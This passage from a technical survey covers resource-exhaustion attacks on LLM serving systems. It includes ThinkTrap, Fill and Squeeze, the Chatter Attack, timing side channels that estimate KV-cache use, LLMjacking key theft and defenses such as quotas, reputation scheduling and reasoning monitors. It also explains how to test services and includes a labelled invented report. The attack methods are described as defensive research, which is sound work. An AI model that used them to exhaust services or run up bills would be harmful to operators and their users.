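To exploit this effect, an attacker needs inputs that take unusually long to process. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced such inputs in 2020 under the name sponge examples. Their method used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of inputs, keeps the ones that cost the most to process, and repeats. Other researchers soon applied the idea to vision. One attack, Phantom Sponges, makes an object detector propose a huge number of candidate boxes. (It is also possible to alter a model so that it is slow on every input, which a later section covers.)

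The obvious way to make an LLM request use more compute is to make the answer longer. Some early attacks used prompts chosen to lower the probability of the token that ends an answer. Choosing these prompts requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which commercial services usually don't provide. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs only the public interface.

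ThinkTrap is an automated search that finds short prompts that make a model give very long answers. It submits a prompt, counts the tokens in the answer, and uses that count to choose the next prompts to try. Searching all possible combinations of words would take far too many attempts, so it searches a much smaller space of numbers and translates each point into text.

Li and colleagues tested this attack on eight models in June and July 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and counted an answer of at least 4,096 tokens as a success. Finding a suitable prompt took about 10,000 tokens for four of the models and at most 100,000 for the rest. In the three cases where the paper gives a price, the search cost between 2 and 44 cents. Large models were no safer than small ones. The attack failed on some older models, such as Llama 2, because they couldn't produce answers that long.

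The prompts worked much less well on other models. Prompts designed for one small DeepSeek model produced answers of under 800 tokens on other members of the Llama family, though they were more effective on models with the same DeepSeek fine-tuning. A service that changes its model may therefore become less vulnerable to existing prompts, at least until the attacker searches for new ones.

The researchers also attacked their own server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer GPUs. They sent 100 of the prompts at 10 per minute, slow enough to stay under a typical per-user rate limit. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. By Little's law, this puts 40 requests in progress at once, and latency did rise steadily until about the fortieth prompt. It then kept rising, slightly more slowly at first, as some of the earlier answers finished.

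The KV caches of unfinished answers accumulated in memory during the attack. At the start, each GPU was using at most 4 GB. By the eightieth prompt, eight minutes into the attack, the busiest GPU was using 8 GB. The server then ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

This server was fairly weak, however, because it used the Transformers library, a general-purpose tool for running models, instead of a specialized serving engine such as vLLM. In a second test, Li and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight data-center accelerators, with software that handled requests in the order they arrived. That service also collapsed after several tens of prompts, even with a filter that stopped repetitive answers.

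The paper's introduction reports its largest effects, a hundredfold increase in latency and a fall in throughput to 1% of normal. The detailed measurements in the evaluation are a better guide, because the introduction describes different hardware and a lower request rate.

### Long requests under continuous batching

The queueing example's main assumption, that a long request occupies the whole server, does not hold under continuous batching. If the engine has 16 slots and a hostile request occupies one for several minutes, the other 15 can still accept and finish short requests.

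Wang and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They ran Qwen3-8B on vLLM with a batch size of 16 and replaced part of the traffic with prompts from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself. Even when 50–75% of requests were malicious, ordinary users' TTFT rose by only 3–5.7%, and their TPOT rose by about 7%.

The researchers also derived a limit on the average delay that one hostile request can add to another user's TTFT:

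added mean TTFT ≤ prefill time of the hostile request / B

B is the number of slots. If the hostile prompt takes 100 milliseconds to read and there are 16 slots, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds. The formula doesn't include the length of the hostile answer because the request occupies only one slot once the engine has read the prompt. As long as the other slots keep becoming free, a 5,000-token answer affects the queue no more than a 500-token answer.

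The formula holds only if utilization stays below 1 − 1/B, or about 94% with 16 slots, and there is free memory. If long answers occupied all 16 slots, the first condition would fail and new requests would have to wait for one of those answers to finish. The formula also describes averages, so an individual user could still face a long wait.

TPOT is less well protected because all the requests in a batch share the GPU's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from memory. Wang and colleagues approximate the time for one decode pass as:

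time per pass ≈ b + a × F / memory bandwidth

F is the number of tokens in the KV caches of all running requests, a is the memory each token takes up, and b covers the work that doesn't depend on F. At 128 KiB per token, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, 50,000 cached tokens take up about 6.6 GB. A GPU that reads 1,000 GB per second needs 6.6 milliseconds to read them on every pass, so one user's long answer makes everyone else's tokens arrive slightly later. In measurements of individual GPU operations, the one that reads the cache took longer as the cache filled, while the arithmetic operations took the same time.

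Long answers also lower throughput if the operator counts requests rather than tokens. Suppose ordinary answers have 100 tokens and an attacker makes 5% of all answers 4,096 tokens long. The average answer then has about 300 tokens. A server that still produces 6,000 tokens per second would complete about 20 requests per second instead of 60.

### When the KV cache fills up

The protection largely disappears once memory runs out. By default, vLLM admits requests strictly in order, so a large request can hold up smaller ones behind it, which is called head-of-line blocking. Suppose the first request in the queue has a 4,096-token prompt and needs 512 MiB, but only 400 MiB is free. A 400-token request behind it needs 50 MiB and would fit, but it has to wait until there is room for the first.

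Running requests need more memory with every token they generate. When memory runs out, vLLM preempts the most recently admitted request and has to recompute it later. An attacker who adds a few tokens when memory is nearly full can therefore make the server repeat thousands of tokens of work on another user's request.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze around these two behaviors. It first fills the KV cache with long answers, then adds small amounts of load to keep the engine preempting requests. They compared it with three older attacks that only aim for long answers. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on a single GPU, averaged over five runs, with timings for ordinary users.

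| Attack | Mean TTFT | p99 TTFT | Mean TPOT | Preemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 34.78 ms | 0 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 48.17 ms | 0 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 11.90 s | 80.03 ms | 538 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 58.05 s | 114.12 ms | 1,104 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain-text prompts | 11.05 s | 400.13 s | 194.45 ms | 618 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 s | 408.86 s | 181.93 ms | 524 |

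LoopLLM barely affected TTFT in the earlier experiment, but here it made the average TTFT 12 times as long because the cache filled up and the engine began to preempt requests. Engorgio sent more than 15 times as many requests as LoopLLM but never triggered a preemption. It raised TPOT by 39% and did not raise TTFT. The paper's claim that older attacks are largely ineffective against modern serving systems is therefore true only while there is enough memory.

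The delays were very uneven. With plain-text prompts, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 400 seconds, which added at least 4 seconds to the 11-second average. The number of preemptions is a poor measure of the damage, since LoopLLM caused almost twice as many preemptions as Fill and Squeeze but a much shorter delay.

The researchers also tested parts of the attack separately. Small requests alone, sent to a server with plenty of free memory, caused no preemptions, and TTFT stayed at its normal level. Filling the cache without the second stage raised the average TTFT to 3.57 seconds, compared with 12.12 seconds for the full attack in the same tests. An operator who prevents the cache from filling therefore stops both stages.

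In a test based on real traffic patterns, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times because other users already occupied much of the cache. The attack's effect on latency also depended on the type of traffic. With short instructions, Qwen3-8B had an average TTFT of 11.05 seconds and a TPOT of 194 milliseconds. With longer conversations, TTFT was lower, at 2.57 seconds, but TPOT was higher, at 254 milliseconds.

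SGLang, the other engine in the study, has a similar weakness. It sets aside memory for up to 4,096 tokens per answer, so it can stop admitting requests while part of the memory is still empty. This made some of the older attacks more effective. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM raised the average TTFT to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. On Qwen3-8B, TTFT ranged from 0.09 to 42 seconds across the attacks, but TPOT was between 48 and 58 milliseconds under all of them, so an operator watching only TPOT would have had little sign of the difference.

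The researchers ran all these attacks on their own machines. The vLLM tests used default scheduling, with no per-customer memory limits and no prompt filtering, so a commercial service with stricter controls should be harder to attack.

### Token timing as a sign of memory use

Every pass reads the whole KV cache, so the gaps between one user's tokens indicate how much memory all users together are taking up. Wang and colleagues collected more than 900,000 pairs of inter-token latency and cache use. A straight line accounted for 65% of the variation in latency with a single request running, and over 95% with 4 or more. The relationship is less regular when the cache is nearly full, because preemptions add long and irregular pauses.

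An attacker who can time individual tokens can therefore estimate how full the cache is. The researchers trained a small classifier to sort these timings into ten levels of cache use, and it chose the right level 87% of the time on their test machine.

The researchers then worked with a company to test whether this also worked on a production service running a 235-billion-parameter model. They observed the service without attacking it. A classifier trained on one copy of the model was right 77% of the time on that copy. When a gateway alternated requests between two copies, the same classifier, without retraining, was right 68% of the time, which is still far better than guessing. However, the classifier needs training data from the same kind of model and hardware.

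In the production test, no gap between pieces of an answer exceeded 200 milliseconds at low load. At high load, 222 of nearly 4 million gaps exceeded half a second, and 56 of those exceeded a full second. A customer would notice these pauses, but they are too rare to show up in a median or even a p99, so it is worth recording the longest gap in each answer as well as its TPOT.

Defenders can use the same relationship. If the TPOT of a fixed probe request rises while the number of incoming requests stays the same, the cache may be filling with unusually long prompts or answers. TPOT can rise before TTFT changes, as in the first experiment on continuous batching. The operator can check the engine's memory statistics to confirm that the cache is filling.

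### What weakens these attacks

The most direct protection against memory exhaustion is a limit on how much of the KV cache one customer can occupy. According to Wang and colleagues, a customer can't fill the cache alone if their quota is below the level at which it saturates. The quota has to apply to the person or company behind the requests, because an attacker could otherwise combine the quotas of several accounts. Ordinary limits on requests per account have the same weakness, and they also do little against a slow attack such as ThinkTrap, which stays within them.

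Limiting answer length also helps, but the limit needed depends on the server. On the four consumer GPUs in the ThinkTrap test, a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and 256 still left the service slow. Only a limit of 128 kept it stable, and that is too short for many ordinary answers.

Wang and colleagues found that Fill and Squeeze had less effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a shorter maximum length in their setup and tends to end its answers early. The attack did not raise the model's average TTFT. TPOT rose from 32.28 to 54.35 milliseconds, so users would have received their answers at about 60% of the normal speed, although Wang and colleagues describe the effect on TPOT as minimal.

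Changes to scheduling can shorten the queue without cutting off long answers. An engine that lets small requests skip ahead removes most head-of-line blocking. Fair queuing, which shares processing between customers instead of serving requests strictly in order, has a similar effect. With either method, requests that are already running still compete for memory bandwidth, so TPOT can remain high. Honest users with long documents may also have to wait while many smaller requests go first.

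Li and colleagues tested a form of fair scheduling against ThinkTrap. Their scheduler gave each answer a fixed allowance of tokens, then paused it and moved it to the back of the queue. The scheduler kept the service available during an attack by one user, whereas the filter for repetitive answers did not. But the interruptions slowed legitimate long answers, and the researchers expect that several attackers working together could still congest the queue.

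More GPUs also help. When Wang and colleagues spread the model across four GPUs instead of two, the same attack caused much shorter delays, and with eight it no longer worked. With the extra memory, the attacker still paid for long answers but never filled the cache. A stronger attack might still succeed, and the operator has to pay for the extra hardware even when no one attacks.

Filters that look for strange text are less reliable. They can catch prompts from attacks such as Engorgio, which often look like gibberish, but Fill and Squeeze also works with ordinary sentences. Hiding the timing is more useful against Fill and Squeeze. If the service collects several tokens before sending them, the attacker can no longer estimate memory use accurately. Wang and colleagues did not test most of these countermeasures, so it is unclear how well they would work together.

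### Stolen keys and denial of wallet

A defense that keeps answers fast may still leave the operator with a large bill. In the earlier example, 5% of answers were 4,096 tokens long, which tripled the total number of output tokens. Other users would hardly notice if the service had continuous batching and enough memory, but an operator who pays a model provider by the token would pay three times as much for output.

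Autoscaling software, which starts more machines when traffic rises and shuts them down when it falls, has a similar effect for operators who run their own models. If an attacker multiplies the traffic by ten and the service grows to match, TTFT and TPOT may stay close to their baselines while the company pays for ten times as many GPUs. The service can slow down briefly while the new machines start.

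The largest reported losses come from stolen access keys. A key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge, so anyone who obtains it can use the model at the owner's expense. The security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024).

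The thefts have since become larger. Infobae, an Argentine news site, describes two cases that the security company Wiz traced in autumn 2026, after intruders broke into platforms where software developers store their keys. In both, someone tested the stolen key with a single request within 30 minutes.

The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz interpreted as checks that it still worked. Heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls to Amazon's Bedrock service in 30 hours. That is about 7 calls per second, more than 5,000 times the rate on the busiest earlier day. The second key stayed quiet for a week. Then a single internet address used it for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of which succeeded. At list prices, the two thefts together cost over $100,000.

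Google reported even higher charges in *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on November 2, 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine quotes the report as saying that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day and that the total at some organizations reached $1 million before they cut off access. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also handled thefts that led to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone discovered them.

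The number of calls is a poor measure of cost. In Google's case, each call cost nearly $2 on average. In Wiz's two cases, if the total was close to $100,000, each successful call cost around 6 cents. The price depends on the model and the length of the prompts and answers, so an operator who counts only requests could badly underestimate the cost of a theft.

Response times are unlikely to reveal this kind of theft. The thieves send their requests straight to the model provider, so the victim's own application never handles them and can't time them. A large provider can also spread a few dozen calls per second across many machines, so the victims' own requests probably stayed fast. This is an inference from how such services work, because the accounts of the Wiz and Google cases describe calls and charges but not latency.

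However, a provider may limit how much each customer can use, and a thief who reaches that limit locks the owner out, as Sysdig pointed out in 2024. The theft then becomes a denial of service, although the owner would probably see rejected requests instead of slow ones. Some thefts are fast enough to resemble a flood. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 per second.

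To catch the rest, the owner needs a baseline of calls, tokens and spending for each key. Even this baseline may miss the early stage of an attack. Help Net Security describes a group that tested keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts, and 14 calls a day would go unnoticed in most companies' traffic. The source of the requests can be a better sign of an attack than their number. In Wiz's cases, the first test came from a home internet connection that was used to try several organizations' keys at once.

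Waiting for the provider's invoice can also be expensive for the owner. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* warns that many accounts scale up automatically and that the billing cycle can hide the loss for hours or days. In Google's most expensive case, the thief was spending about $2,000 a minute.

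## Testing a service for denial of service

An operator can find out how a service would perform under these attacks by running one against a private copy. This test is easy to confuse with a benchmark or a capacity test because all three use the same tools to send requests and record timings.

A benchmark measures how fast a service is on a standard workload, usually to compare models, engines or hardware. A capacity test, often called a load test, measures how much ordinary traffic the service can take before it becomes too slow. Databricks' *Load testing for serving endpoints*, a guide for customers of its model-hosting platform, gives an example. A model takes 40 milliseconds to run and the network adds 10, so a single client gets an answer in 50 milliseconds. If two clients send requests at once and the service can run only one at a time, the second client waits 90 milliseconds. Results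 like these help an operator decide how many copies of the model to run.

A denial-of-service test measures what happens to ordinary users while someone else tries to exhaust the service. Databricks recommends representative requests for a capacity test, but a denial-of-service test also includes requests that ordinary users would rarely send. A service that does well in a capacity test can still do badly under attack. In the Fill and Squeeze experiments, for example, the server responded quickly to normal traffic, but users waited a long time during an attack.

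### Measuring the bystanders

A denial-of-service test should measure the effect on ordinary users, whose requests share the server with the attack. The tester has to time their requests separately, because requests that demand a lot of computation are slow by design. In the earlier example, ordinary requests took 3.59 seconds on average. Suppose the tester replaces 5% of them with requests for 4,096-token answers, which take about 143 seconds each at the same speed. The average for all requests nearly triples, to more than 10 seconds, even if no ordinary user waits longer than before.

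Overall average latency can also hide harm to bystanders. If an overloaded service rejects half of its requests within 10 milliseconds, its average latency may fall even though many of the rejected requests came from bystanders. The tester therefore also has to count the bystander requests that the service rejects, abandons or cuts short.

The simplest arrangement is to send the bystander traffic from its own machine and its own accounts. Requests should follow a fixed schedule (an open loop), and latency should be measured from the time each request was due, to avoid coordinated omission. The mix should include some legitimate long requests, such as difficult math problems or reports on long documents. Without them, a defense that cuts off every long answer would appear harmless to legitimate users.

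### Running the test

The tester needs written permission from whoever runs the service, because without it the test is an attack. If the model runs on shared hardware, the tester also needs permission from the cloud provider, because its other customers have not agreed to take part.

The target should be an isolated copy with the same model, serving engine, settings and type of GPU as the real service. It also needs the same gateway, since rate limits and other defenses often operate there. For a large service, a copy with one or two machines is usually enough if the tester scales the traffic down in proportion.

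Before sending any traffic, the tester sets a hard spending cap, such as a maximum number of machines for the autoscaler or a prepaid balance for a paid model. An alert alone is risky because billing data can arrive hours late.

The test also needs a stop condition. For example, it could end if bystanders' p99 TTFT stays above 60 seconds for two minutes, or if probe requests to the real service slow down at all, which would mean the copy is not properly isolated. A separate program should check these conditions and stop the test automatically. Testers should check beforehand whether closing a connection also cancels the request. If it doesn't, the server may keep generating answers that nobody is waiting for after the test stops, and at 35 milliseconds per token, a 16,000-token answer takes more than nine minutes.

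The tester first measures a baseline with only the bystander traffic running. Several baseline runs are better than one because they show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The tester then raises the rate of ordinary requests in steps until the latency-load curve bends sharply upward, which gives the capacity of the copy. Next, the tester returns bystander traffic to a constant rate below the bend, preferably the rate of the service's busiest normal hour, since attacks such as Fill and Squeeze cost the attacker less at busy times.

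The next stage uses requests that need more computation, without sending them more often. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, did this on a server that received 20 requests per minute. They replaced between 1% and 100% of the ordinary requests with more demanding ones, and response times already fluctuated noticeably at 1%. A drawback of this design is that raising the share of demanding requests leaves fewer ordinary requests to measure, and at 100% there are none.

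Alternatively, the tester can keep the bystander traffic unchanged and add a small second stream of requests at a fixed rate. The tester then increases the length of the second stream's answers in steps, for example from 300 tokens to 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. Since the request rate stays the same, any slowdown comes from the extra computation each request needs. Each step has to last longer than its longest answer takes to generate, or the step will end before the load has fully built up.

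Finally, the tester stops the hostile traffic and measures how long bystanders' p99 TTFT takes to return to its baseline range. This recovery time can be longer than the attack itself, as in the earlier flood example.

### Pass criteria and an invented report

The operator should set the pass criteria before the test, because it is tempting to relax them afterward. The criteria need to cover goodput, p99 TTFT, rejected requests and cost, since a service can improve any one of these by worsening another. For example, rejecting most requests keeps p99 TTFT low for the rest, and starting more machines protects goodput but can triple the bill.

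The following report is invented, and so are its thresholds. A company tests a copy of its chatbot with 12 bystander requests per second, well below the bend at 20. Most of these requests need about 300 tokens, but 2% need about 6,000. The service passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- bystanders' goodput stays at or above 95% of the baseline
- their p99 TTFT is at most 2 seconds
- the service rejects or cuts short at most 1% of their requests
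- the cost per hour is at most 1.5 times the baseline
- recovery takes at most 5 minutes.

The flood adds 40 ordinary requests per second from a single account. The expensive traffic adds one request for a 16,000-token answer every two seconds. Each 30-minute run includes 21,600 bystander requests, of which 216 are slower than the p99.

| Invented run | Goodput (requests/s) | p99 TTFT | Rejected or cut short | Cost per hour | Recovery | Result |
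|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.9 | 0.4 s | 0.1% | $24 | – | – |
| Flood, with a rate limit per account | 11.7 | 0.7 s | 0.3% | $24 | 1 min | Pass |
| Expensive requests, no further defense | 6.8 | 21 s | 3.5% | $24 | 12 min | Fail |
| The same, with autoscaling | 11.6 | 1.6 s | 0.4% | $72 | 2 min | Fail |
| The same, with a 4,096-token limit | 11.6 | 0.9 s | 2.1% | $24 | 3 min | Fail |
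| The same, with a memory quota per account | 11.7 | 0.8 s | 0.4% | $24 | 1 min | Pass |
| The same quota, attack from 20 accounts | 8.9 | 9 s | 2.2% | $24 | 9 min | Fail |

The compute-heavy requests are only 4% of the traffic, but each runs for more than nine minutes. By Little's law, about 280 of them would be in progress at once at normal speed, compared with about 175 bystander requests. Autoscaling protects the bystanders but costs too much. The token limit keeps the service fast but cuts off the 2% of bystanders who need long answers. The test detects this only because its bystander traffic includes requests for long answers.

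The memory quota passes the test until the tester spreads the same requests over 20 accounts. The company would then have to apply the quota per customer instead of per account and test again.

Even if the service passed every row, the result would apply only to the kinds of requests tested. This test used short prompts with long answers, so it provides little evidence about very long prompts or large images. The result can also depend on which attack is used. An operator who had tested the vLLM server from the previous section only with Engorgio would have seen slower output but no increase in TTFT, and would have missed the long waits that Fill and Squeeze caused.

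A pass is also weak evidence that the service would withstand a larger attack, because latency rises steeply near capacity. In the formula from Kong and colleagues, a service at 45% of its limit has 1.8 times its idle latency, and one at 90% has ten times. Doubling the load can therefore turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure. It is more useful to keep increasing the attack until the service fails and then report the smallest attack that broke it.

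### Common defenses against the Chatter Attack

Miao and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of defenses. Their attack puts about 20 tokens of apparent nonsense before a question. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, then begins with a phrase such as "Okay, so I need to add a twist" and produces thousands of tokens expressing doubt about its own reasoning. On grade-school math problems, the attack raised the average output of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 424 tokens to 13,346. A version that needs no access to the model's internals raised it to 7,847.

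Miao and colleagues ran this second version against an emulated service running vLLM on one NVIDIA A800 GPU. A request arrived every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. Ten percent of the requests came from an attacker with 20 accounts on five IP addresses, and the rest were light traffic from 200 ordinary accounts. The table shows the results for selected defenses.

| Setting | Requests running | KV cache in use | TTFT | Tokens per second |
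|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22.4 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defense | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40.1 ms | 60.3 |
| Answers limited to 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 30.0 ms | 71.3 |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 16.3% | 42.9 ms | 56.0 |
| Address blocking, one address | 7.4 | 7.6% | 36.8 ms | 60.1 |
| Address blocking, rotating addresses | 19.3 | 18.7% | 43.8 ms | 52.9 |
| Stopping suspicious answers early | 26.0 | 43.8% | 68.0 ms | 44.2 |
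| Filter for unusual prompts | 11.0 | 11.3% | 38.8 ms | 58.8 |
| Detecting repetitive answers | 9.1 | 9.2% | 39.6 ms | 58.6 |
| Second model judging finished answers | 6.2 | 5.9% | 31.4 ms | 67.5 |

None of the defenses restored normal values, and two left every measure worse than no defense. The output limit worked best overall, and its effect is easy to predict with Little's law. One hostile request arrived about every 30 seconds, and an 8,192-token answer takes about 115 seconds at 71.3 tokens per second, so about four hostile requests should be in progress at once. Adding the usual two requests gives about six, close to the measured 6.2.

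The rate limit allowed each account 20 requests and 10,000 tokens per minute. With 20 accounts, the attacker needed only about one request per account every ten minutes. A single answer at 60 tokens per second produces 3,600 tokens per minute, so neither part of the limit was likely to stop the attack.

Some of the other results are harder to explain. The detector for repetitive answers banned only three accounts for ten minutes each, which is 3% of the total time available to the attacker's 20 accounts, yet the number of running requests fell by almost half. The number of running requests rose when answers were stopped early, although it should fall if requests keep arriving at the same rate. Miao and colleagues suggest that later attack requests used up the freed capacity. Variation between runs is another possible explanation, and the paper gives no error ranges, so the small differences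 in the table are not a reliable basis for choosing between defenses.

The measurements also cover the whole server, including the hostile requests, so they do not show exactly how the attack affected other users. On average, the effect was mild. Even with no defense, TTFT was 40 milliseconds and TPOT about 17 milliseconds, far below the usual targets for a chatbot, so the service might well have passed a test based on goodput. The result is still a warning, because about two hostile requests per minute increased the number of running requests eightfold, and a busier server would have less room for the extra requests.

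Because the background traffic was light, the experiment didn't measure how the defenses affect legitimate long requests, but other figures in the paper give some indication. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult computing tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 5,980 tokens without any attack. An 8,192-token limit would probably cut off some of that work. The blocking rule bans anyone who receives three consecutive answers of more than 5,000 tokens, so it could easily ban a user who runs such tasks. A spending cap in the same experiment allowed about 100,000 output tokens per account, enough for roughly 17 of these tasks.

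### A scheduler that tracks reputation

Fixed limits treat a trusted customer and a new account alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, present a defense that adapts to each user's past requests. It compares the running time, GPU use, memory use and length of each request with those of earlier normal requests. Users whose requests look abnormally expensive lose reputation, and the scheduler serves the users with the highest reputation first. Reputation also determines how long a user's answers can be:

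soft limit = minimum + (current reputation / initial reputation) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum soft limit is twice the average answer length. If the average is 300 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a user who has lost half their initial reputation has a soft limit of 2,348 tokens. Beyond that point, the system makes the token that ends an answer increasingly likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six models against three kinds of attack, with ten ordinary users sending five requests each. In most cases, PD3F gave the ordinary users more than four times the throughput of first-come, first-served scheduling and more than twice that of a scheduler that took users in turn. These figures cover the ordinary users' throughput but not their latency.

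However, the server handled one request at a time, which the researchers chose to make the defense as effective as possible. One long request then blocks every request behind it, so better scheduling helps a great deal. The benefit would probably be smaller under continuous batching. PD3F was also only partly effective when Miao and colleagues tried it against the Chatter Attack. It cut the average answer to the math problems from 13,346 tokens to 6,698, which was still 16 times the normal length.

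PD3F can slow a service that nobody is attacking. With Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced throughput from 0.63 requests per minute to 0.38, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it preserves normal performance. Four of the other five models were faster with PD3F than with first-come, first-served scheduling.

The effect on people who need long answers is largely unknown, because the experiments capped every answer at 4,096 tokens. Someone who regularly asks for longer answers than the average user could get lower priority and shorter answers. To reduce this risk, the system also takes into account the length of the prompt and allows for two separate groups of normal requests. On the test data, between 5% and 7% of the requests its detector flagged with Mistral-7B were normal, and with the other models the figure was below 1%.

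### Stopping runaway reasoning

A service can also check an answer while the model is still writing it. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to read the first one's reasoning step by step. The second model looks for nine kinds of error, including loops and drifting from the question, and interrupts the answer when it finds one.

The researchers tested the monitor against two attacks, using 100 commonsense questions. One attack, Deadlock, made a small DeepSeek model use 34 times as many reasoning tokens as usual. The monitor cut this to 0.11 times the usual number and reduced the running time from 428 seconds to less than 4. The monitor was least effective against the same attack on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, where it reduced token use from 17 times the usual number to 4.7 times.

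A figure below 1 means that the monitor stopped the model before it had reasoned for as long as it normally would. This is a good outcome if the user is an attacker, but an innocent user whose document contains text that someone else planted to slow the model down gets no complete answer.

The monitor wrongly interrupted 2 of 193 examples of correct reasoning (1.04%). Those examples were math solutions, and the monitor used Gemini 3 Flash to check them but GPT-4o in the attack tests, where the false-alarm rate could therefore differ. Longer reasoning is also more likely to trigger a false alarm because the monitor checks every step. If a ten-step answer had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and each step carried the same independent risk, a 200-step answer would have about an 18% chance.

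Monitoring also takes computing power, and the amount grows quickly with the length of the answer because the second model receives all the earlier reasoning each time it checks a new step. For an answer with 200 steps of 50 tokens, its inputs add up to about a million tokens, although prefix caching can avoid most of the repeated work. The checks run alongside the main model, so they usually add little delay. In one failed case, the looping text contained none of the blank lines that the monitor uses to separate steps. The monitor did not receive the text until the loop had finished, and the total time rose from 41.9 seconds to 50.1.

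Wang and colleagues describe the monitor in their abstract as robust against attackers who adapt to it, but write in their discussion that this needs further study. The Chatter Attack would be a useful test because the reasoning it produces keeps changing and looks much like careful thought. The model that Miao and colleagues used to judge finished answers missed up to 65.6% of the hostile ones.

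### What current guidance asks for

The best-known guidance comes from OWASP, a nonprofit software security foundation that publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on LLMs. In the current edition, released on August 3 (OWASP, 2026), unbounded consumption ranks sixth, up from tenth in the 2025 edition. This risk covers both denial of service and denial of wallet. According to Invicti, a security software company, the new version puts more emphasis on requests that take few resources to send but many to answer, and on the resources that reasoning models use.

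OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the previous version of the entry, recommends limits on input size, rate limits, timeouts, a cap on queued actions, and monitoring for unusual resource use. Limits on input size would not stop the Chatter Attack, which adds only about 20 tokens to a prompt, and the rate limit in the emulated service had almost no effect on the attack.

Two of OWASP's other recommendations are closer to what a bystander test measures. One is to prevent any single user or request from using too many resources, and the other is to make the service degrade gracefully under heavy load, so that it keeps partly working instead of failing completely. The 2025 entry sets no numerical thresholds for either.

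OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* focuses on threats specific to AI, leaves conventional security testing to other resources and refers readers to a separate testing guide. OWASP lists its AI Testing Guide as an incubator project, meaning it is at an early stage. To set pass criteria, operators can start with the service's own latency targets and baseline, and with how much they can afford to spend during an attack.

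## What timing shows about a swapped or altered model

A customer who pays for a particular model can't see which model wrote the answers. Smaller models cost less to run, so a dishonest operator can save money by substituting one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the published weights. Since a model's size affects its speed, response times seem a natural way to detect a swap.

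### Kinds of tampering and their expected traces

Tampering is an undeclared change to the model, the serving software or the route a request takes. The table shows how common kinds of tampering should affect timing if the operator does nothing to hide them.

| Undeclared change | TTFT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Falls, mostly for long prompts | Usually falls |
| Heavier compression | Changes little | Falls |
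| Extra hop | Rises by a roughly fixed amount | No change |
| Filter that checks the whole answer | Rises to nearly the full answer time | Close to zero, because the text arrives all at once |
| Another workload on the same GPU | Rises and varies more | Rises and varies more |
| Different weights, same size | No change | No change |

A smaller model is faster because the GPU reads fewer weights for each token. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB and an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. On hardware that reads 4,000 GB per second, reading the weights takes 35 milliseconds for the large model and 4 milliseconds for the small one. But an operator may move the small model to cheaper hardware to save money. If that hardware reads 460 GB per second, reading the small model's weights takes 35 milliseconds, the same as the large model on the faster hardware.

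Compressing a model also speeds it up. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to 35 GB, and reading it takes about 9 milliseconds instead of 35. The actual speedup is smaller because the GPU also has to read the KV cache and unpack the compressed weights.

An extra hop, such as a reseller's server between the customer and the real provider, delays every token by about the same amount. The first token arrives later, but the gaps between tokens stay the same unless the server collects several tokens before passing them on. A filter that checks complete answers delays the first text much more. In the earlier example of a 300-token answer, the user would see it after more than 10 seconds instead of 0.15.

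A second workload on the GPU, such as another company's model or cryptocurrency mining, competes for computing power and memory bandwidth. From outside, the resulting slowdown looks much like a busy period.

Changing a model's weights without changing its size should not affect how long each pass takes, because the GPU performs the same operations on different numbers. Timing should therefore not reveal that a model has been retrained to favor a certain product or given a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that a secret phrase triggers. Total time changes only if the altered model writes longer or shorter answers. Speculative decoding is a possible exception, because a small model trained to match the original may predict the altered one less well, which slows the output.

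The same limit applies to image classifiers, although their running time is far more regular. Replacing ResNet50 with a different classifier would be obvious from the timing on an idle GPU, but a retrained ResNet50 would run exactly as fast as the original.

### Sponge poisoning

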